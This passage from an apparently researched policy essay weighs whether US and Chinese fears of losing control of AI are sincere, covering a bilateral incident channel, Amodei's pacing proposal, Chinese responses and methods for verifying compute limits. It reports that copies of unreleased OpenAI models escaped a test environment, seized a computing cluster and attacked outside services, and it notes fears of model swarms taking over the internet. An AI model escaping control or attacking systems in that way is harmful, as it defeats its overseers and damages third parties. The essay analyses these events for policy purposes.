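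Bessent, who had objected to Chinese scientists in the Capitol, became the dialogue's chief American advocate. In November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted him as saying that the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. His positions may be consistent, since an official can think that Chinese advice on American law is propaganda and still want Beijing to call when something goes wrong.

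The leaders met again at Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that both men thought "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Xinhua's wording about human control covered all AI but committed nobody to anything specific. The accounts are compatible, though neither promise would be easy to check, because a foreign observer cannot see whether a human approved a strike. The same day, Trump told an economic summit in the city that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

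The incident channel was still unfinished on 19 November, when Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that officials would settle its details in the coming days. The China analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends copying the existing talks between the two armed forces on safety at sea. It argues that such talks last when they are regular, narrow in subject and of practical use to both sides.

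The channel could eventually produce better evidence of whether Beijing's fear is sincere than any speech. The accidents VOA described all involved OpenAI's systems and were already public. If Beijing disclosed, before anyone else found out, that a Chinese system had escaped control, it would embarrass a Chinese company and reveal something about what its models could do. A government that only pretended to worry would have little reason to disclose it. Silence would be much harder to interpret, since it could mean that no accident had happened, that nobody in Beijing had heard of one, or that officials had decided not to report it.

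## Where does the Cold War comparison fail for AI?

The comparison is weakest on who would gain from a halt and whether anyone could check it. Either superpower could have given up thousands of warheads and still destroyed the other, but a freeze on AI might leave one country ahead for good. Inspectors could count missiles, but nobody yet has a proven way to count training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. Fear of AI should still be easier to judge than fear of nuclear war in one respect, because a government that fears its own systems can slow them down without waiting for its rival.

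### The alarm comes from companies

The Soviet government issued its warnings while silencing citizens who departed from its line, whereas the loudest American warnings in 2026 came from companies and their staff, and the US government contradicted them. In July, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that their governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him.

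President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI, wins", ABC News reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Representative Greg Casar instead called for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto likened the split to the one between Robert Oppenheimer and President Truman. Oppenheimer led the work on the first atomic bomb and later advised against building the hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered it anyway. This comparison fits 2026 better than one with Brezhnev's government.

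The disagreement makes it less likely that the American alarm is a state campaign, since the president calls it a conspiracy. It also makes the alarm less useful to Beijing. Amodei can delay his own company's next model, but he can't sign a treaty. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev faced a president who meant what he said and officials who mostly disagreed with him. A Chinese official who decides that Amodei is sincere learns even less than Gorbachev did about what Washington will do. The mix of voices will also change, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*.

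### How Chinese commentators read it

The Global Times, owned by the party's People's Daily, published its editorial the day after Amodei's essay. According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), the editorial accused him of wanting to "strangle" Chinese AI to widen the gap before negotiating a slowdown. It cited his requests that Washington keep powerful chips and chipmaking machines from China, stop Chinese companies from training cheaper models on the answers of American ones (distillation), and guard model weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, adds that Amodei wanted action against smuggling and against remote access to data centres outside China.

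Amodei did ask for these things. Anthropic had also written of a window "to lock in that lead" in a policy paper about the state of the competition in 2028. So the Global Times was right that Amodei wants China to stay behind. That doesn't show he is faking the fear, because someone who fears both runaway AI and Chinese AI would ask for the same combination.

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) makes a more detailed case. Its five Chinese authors wrote in June, after Anthropic had argued that the world should have the option of a pause if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together. They point out that the company filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation near $1 trillion, three days before the appeal and released two powerful new models five days after it. Amodei had not signed the 2023 open letter that urged a six-month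 pause. The paper also cites a report that Anthropic engineers were helping an American intelligence agency design offensive cyber operations.

The timing is awkward for Anthropic but not strong evidence. A company might warn of danger before a listing to impress investors, or because its researchers had just become alarmed. Amodei argues, plausibly but conveniently, that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

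The Fudan paper mentions a dispute that fits its reading badly. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon drop two limits on military use, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, and the company put the possible loss at billions of dollars in revenue. The paper treats the dispute as part of Anthropic's publicity, but the risk to revenue suggests that Anthropic will pay for some of its principles, though not necessarily for a slower pace. The suspicion also exists outside China. The paper quotes Altman, who dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing" months before he endorsed Amodei's essay.

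The Global Times then widened the charge. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who refused were both trying to contain China. If restraint and speed both count as containment, no American action could count against the theory. But one of the experts, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, made a testable prediction. He said that no company would actually slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If the delay is real, Ma was wrong about one company, although six weeks is short and outsiders have only Anthropic's word for it.

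Americans can misread Chinese sources in the same way. Alberto, for example, attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, but it came from the newspaper's editorial.

### Fear of one's own machines

Each superpower feared the other's weapons, and nuclear winter added consequences that both would suffer. People who fear losing control of AI also fear what their own country is building. IFP describes how in July several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of models could take over the entire internet, which would hurt China as well as America.

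A Soviet leader who feared a nuclear attack could hope to deter it with missiles, but a more powerful AI system does not protect its owner from losing control of it. A government that professes to fear losing control of AI but does nothing about it at home therefore looks less sincere than the Soviet Union did when it went on building warheads.

However, a government that is also afraid of its rival's AI has the old excuse again. Amodei says he has this fear, and so does China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin. According to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), Chen warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political and ideological security. Someone who sincerely fears a rival's weapon may well want to build faster. An observer therefore has to know which fear a speaker is professing before working out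 what a sincere speaker would do.

AI also produces small accidents before any large one. Nobody could test nuclear winter by burning a few cities, but engineers in both countries can study the attack by OpenAI's agents. They may still disagree about how much they can learn from it about stronger agents.

### Who gains from a freeze

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models about six or seven months behind American ones. If the gap is seven months and American companies stop improving their models for six months while Chinese companies continue at their present speed, the gap shrinks to one month, so the freeze helps the country that is behind. If both countries stop for the same six months, the Americans keep their seven-month lead, even if Chinese companies would otherwise have narrowed it.

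Limits on computing power raise the same problem. An IFP estimate cited by ChinaTalk gives the top American laboratories about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. If the Americans have 160 units and the Chinese have 10, a freeze at present levels would preserve that ratio. An equal ceiling of 20 units would force the Americans to give up seven-eighths of their computing power and let the Chinese double theirs. Negotiators could describe either as a fair limit on both sides.

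The one-sided example probably exaggerates China's gain, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If having no new models to copy halved their speed, the six-month American freeze would cut the gap from seven months to four instead of one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes a similar argument and adds that Chinese companies would find less worth stealing. If American companies kept training but held new models back from the public for longer, they might increase their real lead. The evidence on how much China gains from copying is thin, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

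In the Cold War, a state with fewer warheads could still deter one with more. A small lead in AI might grow if AI systems start to design their own successors, which gives each country a stronger motive to trick the other into stopping. A professed fear of AI therefore deserves less credit when the speaker proposes terms that would also put his own country ahead. An American offer to accept the same limit as its rival would deserve more. Amodei has not proposed one, and wants a pace that preserves the American lead.

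IFP's advice has the same difficulty. It recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to extend the American lead and give Washington more time and leverage. It also wants the two governments to prepare ways to verify limits together. IFP may be right that a country with a comfortable lead can be more careful, but its advice closely resembles the sequence the Global Times described. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing would naturally ask what co-operation on safety means while Washington restricts its access to computing power.

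### What inspectors could see

Missile silos are large and don't move. The Fudan authors point out that a company can train a model secretly in a private data centre, and that outsiders can hardly detect a better algorithm. They say Anthropic cited the INF Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement, but acknowledged that an AI agreement would be harder to verify.

The treaty is a poor precedent for AI because it banned a whole class of missiles, so inspectors did not face McCloy's problem of checking what a state had kept. AI chips have many lawful uses, so inspectors would have to establish what each chip was being used for. Model weights would be even harder to verify because they are a computer file, and a government could delete one copy in front of inspectors and keep another.

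*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do and a verifier re-runs some of the declared work at a site both sides trust. The centre must then show that too little chip time remains unexplained for anyone to have broken the agreement, which is difficult. A centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verifiers can account for 95 per cent, 3.6 million remain unexplained. A banned training run that needed 10 million chip-hours would not fit into one month's unexplained time at one centre, but it would fit if spread over three months or three such centres.

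*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) takes nuclear treaties such as START as possible models and proposes a device that would record all the data entering and leaving a cluster of chips. The design is still schematic. Even if the device worked, it would supply only raw evidence. Verifiers would still have to check that the declared computations were the ones actually run and that they complied with the agreement.

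Both methods also depend on knowing where the chips are. To find hidden sites, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records, and inspections of suspect buildings. To make sure that a declared data centre has no concealed rooms, it suggests checking the building's design, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear plants. By the paper's own account, a data centre that was under water or otherwise well hidden by careful operators would be hard to find with these methods.

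Most of the equipment still has to be developed. IFP wants the American government and industry to build test facilities and one fully verifiable data centre. The Fudan researchers expect models to go through several generations while diplomats negotiate.

Amodei's embedded evaluators could learn more than any camera, since they would have much the same access as employees, but he proposes them as a check on domestic companies. If Washington and Beijing exchanged evaluators, Khrushchev's complaint about spying would be stronger. An American inspector at Votkinsk could not leave with a missile, but an evaluator with access to a model's weights might be able to copy the whole model. An honest government therefore has a better reason to refuse inspectors than Khrushchev had, so a refusal would reveal even less about its intentions. With checks this weak, each government needs more confidence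 in the other's sincerity before it can safely agree to stop.

### The science is disputed again

The comparison does hold in one respect, because experts disagree about the danger itself, as they did with nuclear winter. Gary Marcus, an American AI researcher cited in the Fudan paper, called Anthropic's June report a "bait and switch" because most of its evidence concerned faster programming under human supervision rather than machines that improve themselves. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that this would require.

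IFP found mixed evidence. The research organisation METR estimates that AI will be able to do over 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. Anthropic's measurements suggest that progress has been faster with its recent models, but independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP concluded that rapid automation of research is likely enough to justify preparation, but that nobody knows how much it would speed up AI or how dangerous that would be.

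Anthropic's stock market plans cannot settle this disagreement, any more than Soviet propaganda could settle how much soot a burning city would produce. In the editorial that attacked Amodei, the Global Times itself claimed that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", as quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. The newspaper may have raised this risk only to argue against American restrictions, but it could still be right that two countries working apart will have more accidents than two that share what they learn.
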